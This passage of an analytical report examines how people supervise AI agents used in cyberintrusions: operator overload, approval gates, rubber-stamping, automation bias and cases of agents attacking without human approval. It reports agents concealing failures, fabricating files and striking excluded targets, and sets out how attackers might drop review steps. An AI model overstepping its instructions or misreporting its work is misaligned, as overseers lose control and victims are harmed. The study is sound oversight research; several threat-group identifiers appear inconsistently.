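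Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an operator running hacking agents, and three agents is far below the fan-outs calculated for GTG-1002. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each project had only six tasks, some of which depended on each other, and most of the developers were fairly new to running agents in parallel. The tasks were also short, so agents needed attention every few minutes, while GTG-1002's agents ran for hours. The dashboard's effect does carry over. It let people run more agents but didn't make them feel better able to correct one.

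An operator also cannot read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens per second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), while an average adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and an operator with thirty targets can only read summaries.

Far larger numbers are possible with robots. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, describes field trials in which Adams and colleagues showed in 2023 that one person could supervise 100 ground and air robots, though the person's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. Supervision is also looser at that scale, because the person gives orders to groups of robots and cannot choose each one's route.

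The number of targets may also change during an operation, as it did when GTG-10007's agents added newly found organizations to their list. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect people. In two studies, 34 volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its color and rate their mental workload.

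The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. These changes made little difference to accuracy, but people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same. The second study used up to 24 drones and larger changes. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more and improved when it dropped by that much. Several volunteers described sudden increases as stressful.

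Watching dots for seven seconds is very different from reading reports on break-ins, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most such monitoring. Still, an operator whose agents add ten targets overnight will probably have more trouble supervising them the next morning than one whose list grew to the same length over a week.

Crandall and colleagues used measurements from one group to predict how quickly 24 other volunteers, each directing three robots, would find nine goals. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complicated mazes with robots that needed frequent directions, the volunteers had too many robots to manage, and they did better than predicted because they stopped trying to manage all three. They parked the robots in different areas and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby.

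An overloaded intruder can do the same, with less to lose, by working on the two victims that look most promising and ignoring the other 28 until something turns up. Attackers who care only about the total haul may therefore need very little supervision of most intrusions, but no human is supervising the AI while an intrusion is neglected.

### What an overloaded operator can do

An operator who receives more requests than they can review can let the agents wait, shorten the reviews, approve requests in groups or remove some of the approval gates. A group can also add operators, but only if it has people it trusts.

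Making the system wait for a person's decision preserves the most control. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief about military AI, the whole decision cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. The article describes this as a serious handicap for defenders who need to fix a flaw quickly, but an intruder usually chooses when to attack and can often wait. Under *SARC*'s version of this rule, an action counts as refused if no reviewer answers in time, so a busy day causes delays instead of unreviewed actions.

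*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is about legitimate organizations, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. When review requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. GTG-1002's operators could have applied the same rule by starting fewer intrusions at once.

Shortening reviews is the easiest change because it needs no new software and the operator can do it without telling anyone. Cutting them from six minutes to three would reduce the average wait with thirty targets from 34 minutes to three to four minutes, and raise the theoretical fan-out from 26 to 51. Whether the operator can still judge properly in three minutes depends on what they skip, and people under pressure tend to skip checking.

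Grouping approvals saves more than reading time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: finding the robot that needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. An operator who reads ten similar requests in one sitting does much of the first two parts only once. Approving a method once for many targets saves even more time. If GTG-50020's operator had spent an hour studying the one method it used against about thirty AI companies, the review would have averaged about two minutes per company.

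Removing gates raises the fan-out just as shortening reviews does. If the agents skip every second gate, they work twice as long between reviews, and the fan-out again rises from 26 to 51. Removing gates is usually the better choice, provided the operator removes the right ones, because the remaining reviews can be as careful as before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modeling study, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and examines which requests should get it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending irreversible or unfamiliar ones to a person.

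That division makes sense for a company or an authorized tester, but a criminal may divide the decisions differently. He cares about being discovered and about wasting time on worthless data, but has little reason to care whether the victim can recover from a deletion. He might therefore keep the gate before a noisy exploit and drop the one before a destructive command.

Adding a second operator can cut waiting time by far more than half. If one operator spends 90 percent of the time on six-minute reviews, a second who can take any request cuts the average wait from 54 minutes to about a minute and a half. Both operators must know enough about every target to step in, and the files that Claude kept for GTG-1002 would have helped with that. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several people sharing a group of robots, found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below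 their maximum capacity. That would give an attacker a reason to hire before the existing operators are fully busy.

The Cipher Brief's article argues that organizations should choose openly between slowing or narrowing the system until a real review is possible, and admitting that the decision is effectively autonomous and designing for that. Criminals face the same choice, though they do not have to admit which option they take.

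### When a veto can arrive in time

A queue at a gate delays the agents, while a queue in front of someone who holds only a veto lets them continue. A veto works only if the operator can notice the action, understand it and stop it before it has an irreversible effect:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time to irreversible effect

*SARC* applies a similar test to requests sent to human reviewers. It compares the expected wait with the "reversibility window", the time during which someone can undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, the reviewer is too slow, however careful they are.

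An operator who takes 30 seconds to react to agents making two requests per second is 60 requests behind. If an agent deletes a database in five seconds, even an operator already watching the right log has only those five seconds to read the command, realize what it will destroy and stop it. No plausible amount of skill or attention makes a veto effective against an action that fast. The operator would need a gate that holds the action for approval, or a rule that forbids it.

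Software can give an operator time by announcing an action and pausing before taking it, as Cummings and Mitchell's drones did for 30 seconds. The pause helps only if the operator is free. If occasional 30-second warnings waited in the same queue as the six-minute reviews, about 48 percent would expire before the operator looked at them at 50 percent load, and about 89 percent would at 90 percent load. Fewer would expire if warnings could interrupt reviews, but the interruptions would break the operator's concentration.

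The designer also has to decide what happens when the pause ends without an answer. *SARC*'s rule is to refuse unanswered actions, which replaces the veto with a requirement for approval. In its example, a purchasing system holds any order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and rejects it unless a manager approves it in that time.

A data transfer that lasts for hours gives an operator much more time to intervene. In the drone experiment, people took an average of 264 seconds to notice a problem they had missed and 82 seconds to deal with one, or about six minutes in total. At that pace, an operator would let through less than 2 percent of a steady six-hour transfer before stopping it. The ShinyHunters affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in 34 hours, or about six sets every six minutes.

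The theft of each record becomes irreversible when that record leaves the network, so a veto can limit the loss but not prevent it. A veto helps less if the agents copy the most valuable files first. An authorized tester who has promised not to remove any customer data needs a gate, because removing even one record breaks the promise.

Whether an operator can stop a transfer in time also depends on when they hear about it. In GTG-1002's database example, an operator who relied on the final report would not have known during the hours of copying that there was anything to stop. A progress report every half hour would have let the operator stop the copying without adding an approval gate, though an operator supervising thirty targets would then receive one report a minute.

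Finally, the order has to reach whatever is doing the copying. Shutting down GTG-20006's agents, for example, would not necessarily have cancelled the scheduled jobs that did some of its copying. The operator would also have needed to know that those jobs existed and where they were running.

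## How approval turns into rubber-stamping

An approval gate makes the agents wait for an operator's answer, but if the operator approves every request, the intrusion proceeds as it would without the gate, only more slowly.

Rubber-stamping means approving an action without an examination that could have changed the decision. The length of a review is not enough to tell whether the reviewer rubber-stamped the action, because an expert may spot a bad command in three seconds, while a novice can study it for ten minutes without understanding it.

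Research on why reviewers stop examining what they approve comes mostly from hospitals, armies and software companies, because criminals do not take part in such studies. Some of the causes apply to intrusions better than others.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice or miss problems the machine did not point out.

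*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

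*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The study compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

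Everyone in that experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably helped. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI code auditors, lists deciding first among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Operators at an approval gate usually see the proposal before forming their own view. GTG-1002's operators received findings and recommendations together, so the radiologists are probably the closer comparison.

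Expertise helps too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. When experts did their usual kind of work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced intruder judging a familiar technique should therefore resist bad advice better than the man who breached 14 companies without understanding how. But an intruder often has only the agents' reports to go on, whereas a radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the mammogram again.

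### Vigilance when problems are rare

People look less carefully for problems they seldom find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore review a more reliable agent's work less carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and answered an agent's permission prompts as they came up. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

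Anthropic published this test while making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The test also cannot isolate the effect of dangerous commands being rare, because no comparison group saw them more often.

Network defenders show a similar drift. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts working with an AI assistant called CyberAlly. At first they checked all its suggestions by hand. As it proved accurate, they began to step in only when they thought it necessary. The paper treats this as well-earned trust. It may be, but telling it apart from fading vigilance would require testing whether the analysts still caught errors.

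In intrusions, bad proposals may be too common for vigilance to fade in this way. Claude exaggerated often enough to regularly remind GTG-1002's operators to check its work. But serious mistakes, such as a command that wipes a server or alerts the defenders, are presumably much rarer. As models improve, operators will also lose these reminders and be less prepared for the mistakes that remain.

### Fatigue from repeated requests

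In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. A long run of safe prompts also makes danger seem rarer, so the decline may reflect both fatigue and reduced vigilance.

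Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Toolmakers also acknowledge the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Perplexity and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Gomes and McPeak make a similar point about the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

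Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily fix rubber-stamping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some left the decisions to a model, and some wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, had to ask about, or must never do.

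The rule-writers saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60 percent for people who reviewed each action. They had mostly told the agent to ask, and then said yes when it did. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, a person had approved 133.

Eighteen prompts are hardly enough to exhaust anyone, so fatigue cannot explain much of the result. Some participants may have liked the extra actions. The three designs also differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment does not show that fewer prompts made people less careful.

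Other users deal with fatigue by turning off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer.

How much fatigue matters in an intrusion depends on which steps need human approval. GTG-1002's operators made perhaps four to six decisions per target, spread over hours, which is light work compared with a programmer's day. An operator who keeps a coding tool's ordinary prompts on must approve individual commands and will tire much sooner. The extortionist in the 2025 "vibe hacking" case did not face this problem because he had "disabled confirmations".

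### Relying on the agent's own summary

Some approvals fail because the prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that in 31 of the 290 cases of file damage, the user approved a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Such a prompt might name a script but not show its contents. Every report came from someone who had a problem, so these numbers cannot show how often uninformative prompts lead to damage.

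Even a readable summary can be uninformative. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. They add that agents sometimes conceal failures by reporting unsupported results or fabricating files. They also worry about a feedback loop in which agents trained on users' approvals learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept.

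More explanation does not reliably reduce rubber-stamping. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a data-labeling experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to make even simple corrections to an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

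Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a comparison in which the reviewer was another model. It was given the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools returned. When Anthropic added those back, the reviewer did worse on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic does not say how much worse, but suspects that the agent's framing influenced the decision. A model does not get bored or impatient to finish work, so the extra material itself seems to have caused the decline.

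This cause fits intrusion work best, because operators depend on the agents for most of what they know about the victim's network. If an agent mistakes a live hospital database for a test copy and reports it as one, the operator can't find the error by reading the report more carefully, so even an hour of review could not change the decision.

### Pressure not to delay

Deadlines change how people use advice, but they don't always cause more mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

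The AI improved the experts' results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases its wrong advice led them to change a correct estimate. This happened no more often under the time limit, but the experts relied on the AI more when hurried, and when they accepted bad advice, their answers ended up further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research is mixed, with some studies finding that people rely on automation less when time is short.

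Pressure can also come from an organization. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted skipping reviews when short of time. Security staff surveyed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about over-relying on AI than about AI making things up, but many wanted to adopt it anyway because competitors were doing so.

Waiting becomes risky for an intruder mainly once the agents are inside the network, which is also when they request approval for actions that are hard to undo. A state operator may also have a superior who wants results.

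#### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known argument about review time concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published testimony from six intelligence officers. According to Utrecht University's summary, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. The central claim, excerpted in Longreads (2024), is that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.

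One officer, "B.", described spending 20 seconds on each target, confirming only that the target was a man, and handling dozens of targets a day. Common Dreams quotes B. as claiming to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". B. also recalled that officers checked for errors at first but later came to rely on the system. According to The Conversation, another Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that a human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

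The military gives a very different account. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*, it said that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under the military's directives and international law. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that the military described its tools as ways to manage intelligence. Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. In a footnote, they call the early reports that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

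The two accounts can both be true, since the military describes what its rules required and B. describes what one officer did. B.'s 20 seconds also covered only one stage of review, with a further examination to come before a strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had investigated each name. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, while spending an hour on each would occupy 18 or 19 analysts for a full year. Records of who reviewed what, and for how long, could settle the question, but neither side has published them.

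If the reviews really were that short, RUSI thinks the likely cause was a combination of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tired analysts. An army at least has directives that an officer can be accused of ignoring, while a criminal group may have none.

### How people supervise AI agents now

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, the tool that both GTG-1002 and the 2025 extortionist used. Anthropic collected these figures between late 2025 and mid-2026, mostly from people writing software.

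| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 93 percent in an earlier count, 97 percent by August 2026 |
| Plans that users rejected | 39 percent |
| Sessions in which the user let everything run without approval | About 20 percent for new users, over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5 percent for new users, about 9 percent for experienced ones |
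| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some commands run unasked | 49.5 percent in June 2026 |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission prompts bypassed | 25 percent |

Users reject 39 percent of plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands, perhaps because plans come up less often and are written in ordinary language. But they also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the higher rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

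Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a reassuring explanation of how users' behavior changes with experience. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this account, users move from being *in* the loop to being *on* it. The rise in interruptions with experience supports this, and the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which an impatient user would notice without supervising the agent's work.

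The same analysis found less human involvement in harder work. People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of the simplest actions taken through Anthropic's API and 67 percent of highly complex ones, such as finding unknown software flaws. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often cannot see what review its customers do elsewhere.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated reviewer instead of approval prompts. Approval rates measured after that date will therefore cover a different set of requests. The reviewer may be of little use to intruders, because it is meant partly to block actions aimed outside the user's own environment.

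### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose agents make 100 proposals, of which 10 are bad. A careful reviewer rejects eight of the bad ones and two good ones. A second reviewer rejects 10 at random, and so has the same 90% approval rate as the careful one.

| Reviewer | Approved | Bad proposals caught | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
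| Rejects 10 at random | 90 | 1 on average | 9 on average | 9 on average |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The approval rate sets only an upper limit on how many bad proposals the reviewer caught. Someone who approves 97 of 100 proposals has rejected three, so if 10 were bad, they caught at most three of them. If only three were bad, the same reviewer may have made no mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its users' prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its 97 percent approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and the planted command is much stronger evidence.

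A change in the rejection rate is just as hard to interpret, because rejections fall both when reviewers get tired and when agents improve. Even if Anthropic published how often GTG-1002's operators rejected proposals, outsiders couldn't interpret the figure without knowing which proposals should have been rejected.

### Better ways to measure review

Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures of how reviewers handle proposals. The most direct is planting known errors, and a few are enough to expose a bad reviewer. Someone who normally catches 80 percent of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about three times in 10,000. Finding all five is weaker evidence of a good reviewer, because someone who catches only half of all errors would still do it about 3 percent of the time. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and in a live intrusion somebody would have to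 make sure the agents never acted on them.

Review time is useful when compared with the amount of text to read. GTG-1002's shortest review before exploitation lasted about two minutes, enough for an average adult to read 450 words at about 225 words a minute. If the agents' report ran to 2,000 words, the operator read less than a quarter of it or skimmed. A longer review doesn't by itself show careful reading, since the operator may have been away from the screen. Mitchell and colleagues would look for patterns, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agents' work becomes more complicated.

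It also matters whether the reviewer looks at raw evidence, such as the server's response, instead of the agent's description of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and comparing agents' summaries with the logs afterward. Reviewers also need to understand what they see. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft program in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes on government systems for engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not know what they were implementing.

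Finally, a review that matters should sometimes change what happens. The clearest test is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, then compare both with the outcome. Counting refusals is not enough because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents normally look for another route after a refusal. If an operator blocks one way into a server but overlooks the next, the agent still gets in.

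All of these measures can become unreliable once reviewers know about them. Employees can leave the approval window open to lengthen their review time, or refuse requests at random to raise their refusal rate. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers may use for other purposes. Someone investigating an intrusion afterward can't plant errors, but a log of the operator's messages would at least show how quickly the operator answered and whether they ever asked to see the evidence.

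### When quick approval is reasonable

A short review is not necessarily a bad one. Checking costs time, and it pays only when

chance that the proposal is bad × chance that the review catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of the review

Suppose one proposal in 100 is bad and a review catches 80 percent of the bad ones. If a mistake takes 10 minutes to fix, each review saves 4.8 seconds on average, so a longer review takes more time than it saves. If a mistake destroys a 40-hour week of work, up to about 19 minutes of review is worthwhile.

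Many users seem to reason this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who lets agents write all of his code without asking him, often in three or four sessions at once. But when an agent reviews other people's code for him, he checks each item himself. Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not require approving every action, so long as a person can step in when it matters.

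An automated reviewer may also do routine checks better than a person. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In Anthropic's earlier test on the 52 cases of overstepping, the automated reviewer missed 17 percent, and the company did not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

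This is a good argument for approving reversible, familiar actions quickly, or for not requiring approval at all. The argument is weaker when nobody knows how often the proposals are bad, because operators who no longer check them can't find out whether skipping the checks is justified.

#### Who pays for the mistake

How much review a command justifies depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a proposed command has a one in 100 chance of crashing a hospital's server. A crash would lose the hospital a week of work, while the attacker would need 10 minutes to find another way in. If review catches 80 percent of such mistakes, the hospital's loss would justify 19 minutes of review, but the attacker's own loss justifies less than five seconds. For an attacker who does not care about the hospital, it is therefore rational to approve the command at a glance.

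An extortionist has reason to be more careful about mistakes that hurt him, such as an invented finding that embarrasses him in a ransom negotiation. A spy who wants to stay hidden would be more careful with a hospital's server than the extortionist would, because a crash brings in investigators.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever reviews an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. A company can assign the review to another department, but in a criminal group, everyone who might review a break-in stands to gain from it.

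An attacker also doesn't have to prove to a regulator or anyone else that a human was in the loop. The Cipher Brief argues that a rubber stamp adds the delay of human review without its protection. A company may accept that for appearances, but an attacker who notices that he approves every request has little reason to keep the approval step.

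## Intrusions run without approval gates

By 2026 some attackers no longer approved individual steps. They gave an agent a goal and left it to work, or built the goal into a program that ran continuously. In the case with the fullest logs, the agent failed to break into anything, while its operator stole data from three organizations by hand.

### One instruction to an agent

In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe, who is based in Zhuhai and claims to be a security researcher. The hacker used an agent that ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek and received instructions through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from May 7, 2026, and found the task that started the session but no later input from knaithe.

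The agent first targeted a known critical flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 installations on the internet and identified one as vulnerable. The attack failed because of how the owner had set up the server. The agent noted that there were few installations and that probably none could be exploited, then looked for a more promising flaw.

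The agent counted how many installations of ten kinds of software were online, then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for recent attack code, sorted by popularity. It chose n8n, which automates office tasks, partly because 258 users had starred code that exploits a flaw in it. The agent took the stars as a sign that attackers were using the flaw widely, but they are weak evidence because starring takes one click and defenders star attack code too.

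About 25,000 n8n installations were in China. The agent sampled roughly 100, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not break into any of them. It rechecked the attack code and found that the method needed a feature that required a login on the most promising server. The recovered log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 remaining servers and found none where the method would work.

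The log does not show that knaithe chose n8n or any of these servers. The agent may also have decided to search in China, the country whose police could most easily arrest its operator.

### The agent's results and knaithe's own

Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets, but that figure combines the agent's work with knaithe's. The recovered session accounts for fewer than 200, even counting every Langflow installation and every n8n server in the sample. The rest presumably came from manual work or from other sessions.

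All the confirmed damage came from manual work. knaithe stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a programming tool. knaithe also attacked nine web servers and three remote-access systems, without confirmed success. The total may be higher, because knaithe deleted a file listing an unknown number of other hosts that had been attacked.

The comparison is not a fair test of agents against people, because the agent and knaithe attacked different products and the agent might have succeeded with the flaws that worked for knaithe. It is also unclear how many hours the manual work took.

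Unit 42 concludes that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because only the owners' settings stopped it. But finding servers with the right settings is a large part of the job, and the agent committed to n8n before it noticed what the attack required. A knowledgeable reviewer might have asked about those requirements first. The mistake did knaithe little harm, though, because the wasted time was the agent's.

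Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing "hundreds of hours" of target analysis in minutes. That estimate seems high. The agent surveyed ten kinds of software and probed about 40 addresses, and a person who spent an hour on each would have needed 50 hours. Attackers have long used ordinary scanning scripts to do such checks much faster than that.

### What knaithe could have known

When the session began, knaithe knew the task, the agent's tools, and the written procedures for using some of them, but could not have known that the agent would abandon Langflow or which 100 of 25,000 servers it would sample.

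Once the agent was running, more information was available to knaithe, because a log on a machine knaithe controlled recorded the agent's reasoning at each turn. An operator reading the log live could have seen the switch to n8n and objected. Unit 42 does not report whether knaithe read any of it or whether the agent sent progress messages, so knaithe may have been on the loop or out of it.

Even a careful reader of the log might not have learned who the victims were. In the steps Unit 42 describes, the agent checked software versions and login requirements but did not look up who owned the servers. A vulnerable n8n server at a hospital would have looked much like one at a student's home.

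Researchers have the log only because the agent mistakenly started a file server in its home directory instead of a separate folder, in response to a command that knaithe sent over Telegram. Anyone on the internet could then read the attack scripts, target lists, access keys and session logs. knaithe was otherwise fairly careful and had emptied folders of attack code after using them.

The agent seems to have done what knaithe asked, but in the wrong folder. An approval request that named the folder would have given knaithe a chance to notice the mistake, whereas a message confirming only that the file server was running would have looked like success. A veto would have been useless once an outsider had copied the files, and knaithe had no way to know when that happened.

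The command also shows that knaithe gave the agent orders on at least one other occasion. "One instruction" describes the recovered session, and the full campaign may have involved many more instructions.

The clearest refusal in this case came from OpenAI, which told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Although knaithe had set several coding tools to act without asking permission, this had no effect on the checks that AI companies run on their own servers. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed knaithe toward DeepSeek.

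### Google's finding on exploit_agent

On November 16, 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system it calls exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google's claim that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Two months earlier, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

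exploit_agent works from the security fixes that software makers publish. Using several AI models, it compares popular web applications before and after each fix, infers what was wrong, writes an attack and launches it against systems that have not installed the fix. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that it does not ask for approval before attacking.

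Google's evidence comes from a server that the attackers left exposed. It held the software, data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and keeping access to web servers. One script removed rival attackers' access tools.

The suspected targets are French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name the organizations or confirm that attackers compromised all of them (Lazzaroni, 2026, *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*). It also did not disclose how many attacks succeeded (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

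Google thinks a Russian speaker built the system, ran it or both, because it found comments in Russian. It has not named a group or a government. One comment, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". Somebody therefore had to supply keys before the system could run, and there was apparently a chat where they might otherwise have typed them.

#### How much the claim covers

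Reporters and researchers differ in how cautiously they describe the finding. Otto writes that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that it was the first case Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the attack and breaking in. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described a system "set up to go from" a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

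Vanderlee's version is narrower than Otto's because it covers only the break-in. The stolen data shows that somebody or something went further, but exploit_agent may not have taken it. A person could have run the password and network scripts by hand on the servers the system had broken into. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

exploit_agent was not the first agent to attack a live victim without step-by-step approval. In July, Sysdig had already described the JADEPUFFER attack, which an agent seems to have carried out with nobody checking its work. Google still said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous system in use. It may have meant only what its own analysts had observed, or it may require that the AI also find the flaw. By either standard, exploit_agent could be the first such system.

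Google's phrase also leaves open whether anyone was watching, since a system with no human in the loop can still have a human on the loop who monitors it. The configuration on the exposed server is good evidence that attacks ran without an approval gate, but it is weak evidence of whether the operator was watching them.

### Decisions made beforehand

A person still has to make many decisions before such a system starts, and one of them went wrong in a third case, from August and September 2026. An attacker used AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, a few days after its maker issued emergency fixes. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the campaign reached 440 servers in 48 countries. According to SC Media, the attacker developed the attack in a private lab and eventually deployed hundreds of agents.

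GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that the attacker had tried to avoid organizations in 28 countries. In some instances, agents attacked victims there anyway.

| Operation | Settled beforehand | Left to the agents | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| knaithe's session | The task, the tools and some written procedures | Which software to attack, which servers to try and when to give up | Whether knaithe followed the session |
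| exploit_agent | The type of software to study, and that attacks would start automatically | Finding each flaw and writing the attack | Who chose the French sites, and who carried out the later steps |
| PaperCut campaign | The software to attack, and 28 countries to avoid | Much of the work on each server | Why the exclusions failed, and who approved the wider launch |

Whether these decisions amount to control depends on what they were meant to control. Like the Russian group that relied on standing instructions, these operators had time to think but little information about particular cases. exploit_agent's operator had even less information than most. Many of the fixes exploit_agent would work from did not exist when it started, so the operator had agreed in advance to attacks through flaws that nobody could yet have described to them.

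An operator like this chooses the kind of attack and can presumably stop every attack by switching off the server, but doesn't control any single break-in, since they learn of it afterward if at all. They are still responsible for each one because they built a machine to break into whatever it can, which is the decision that matters most to the victims.

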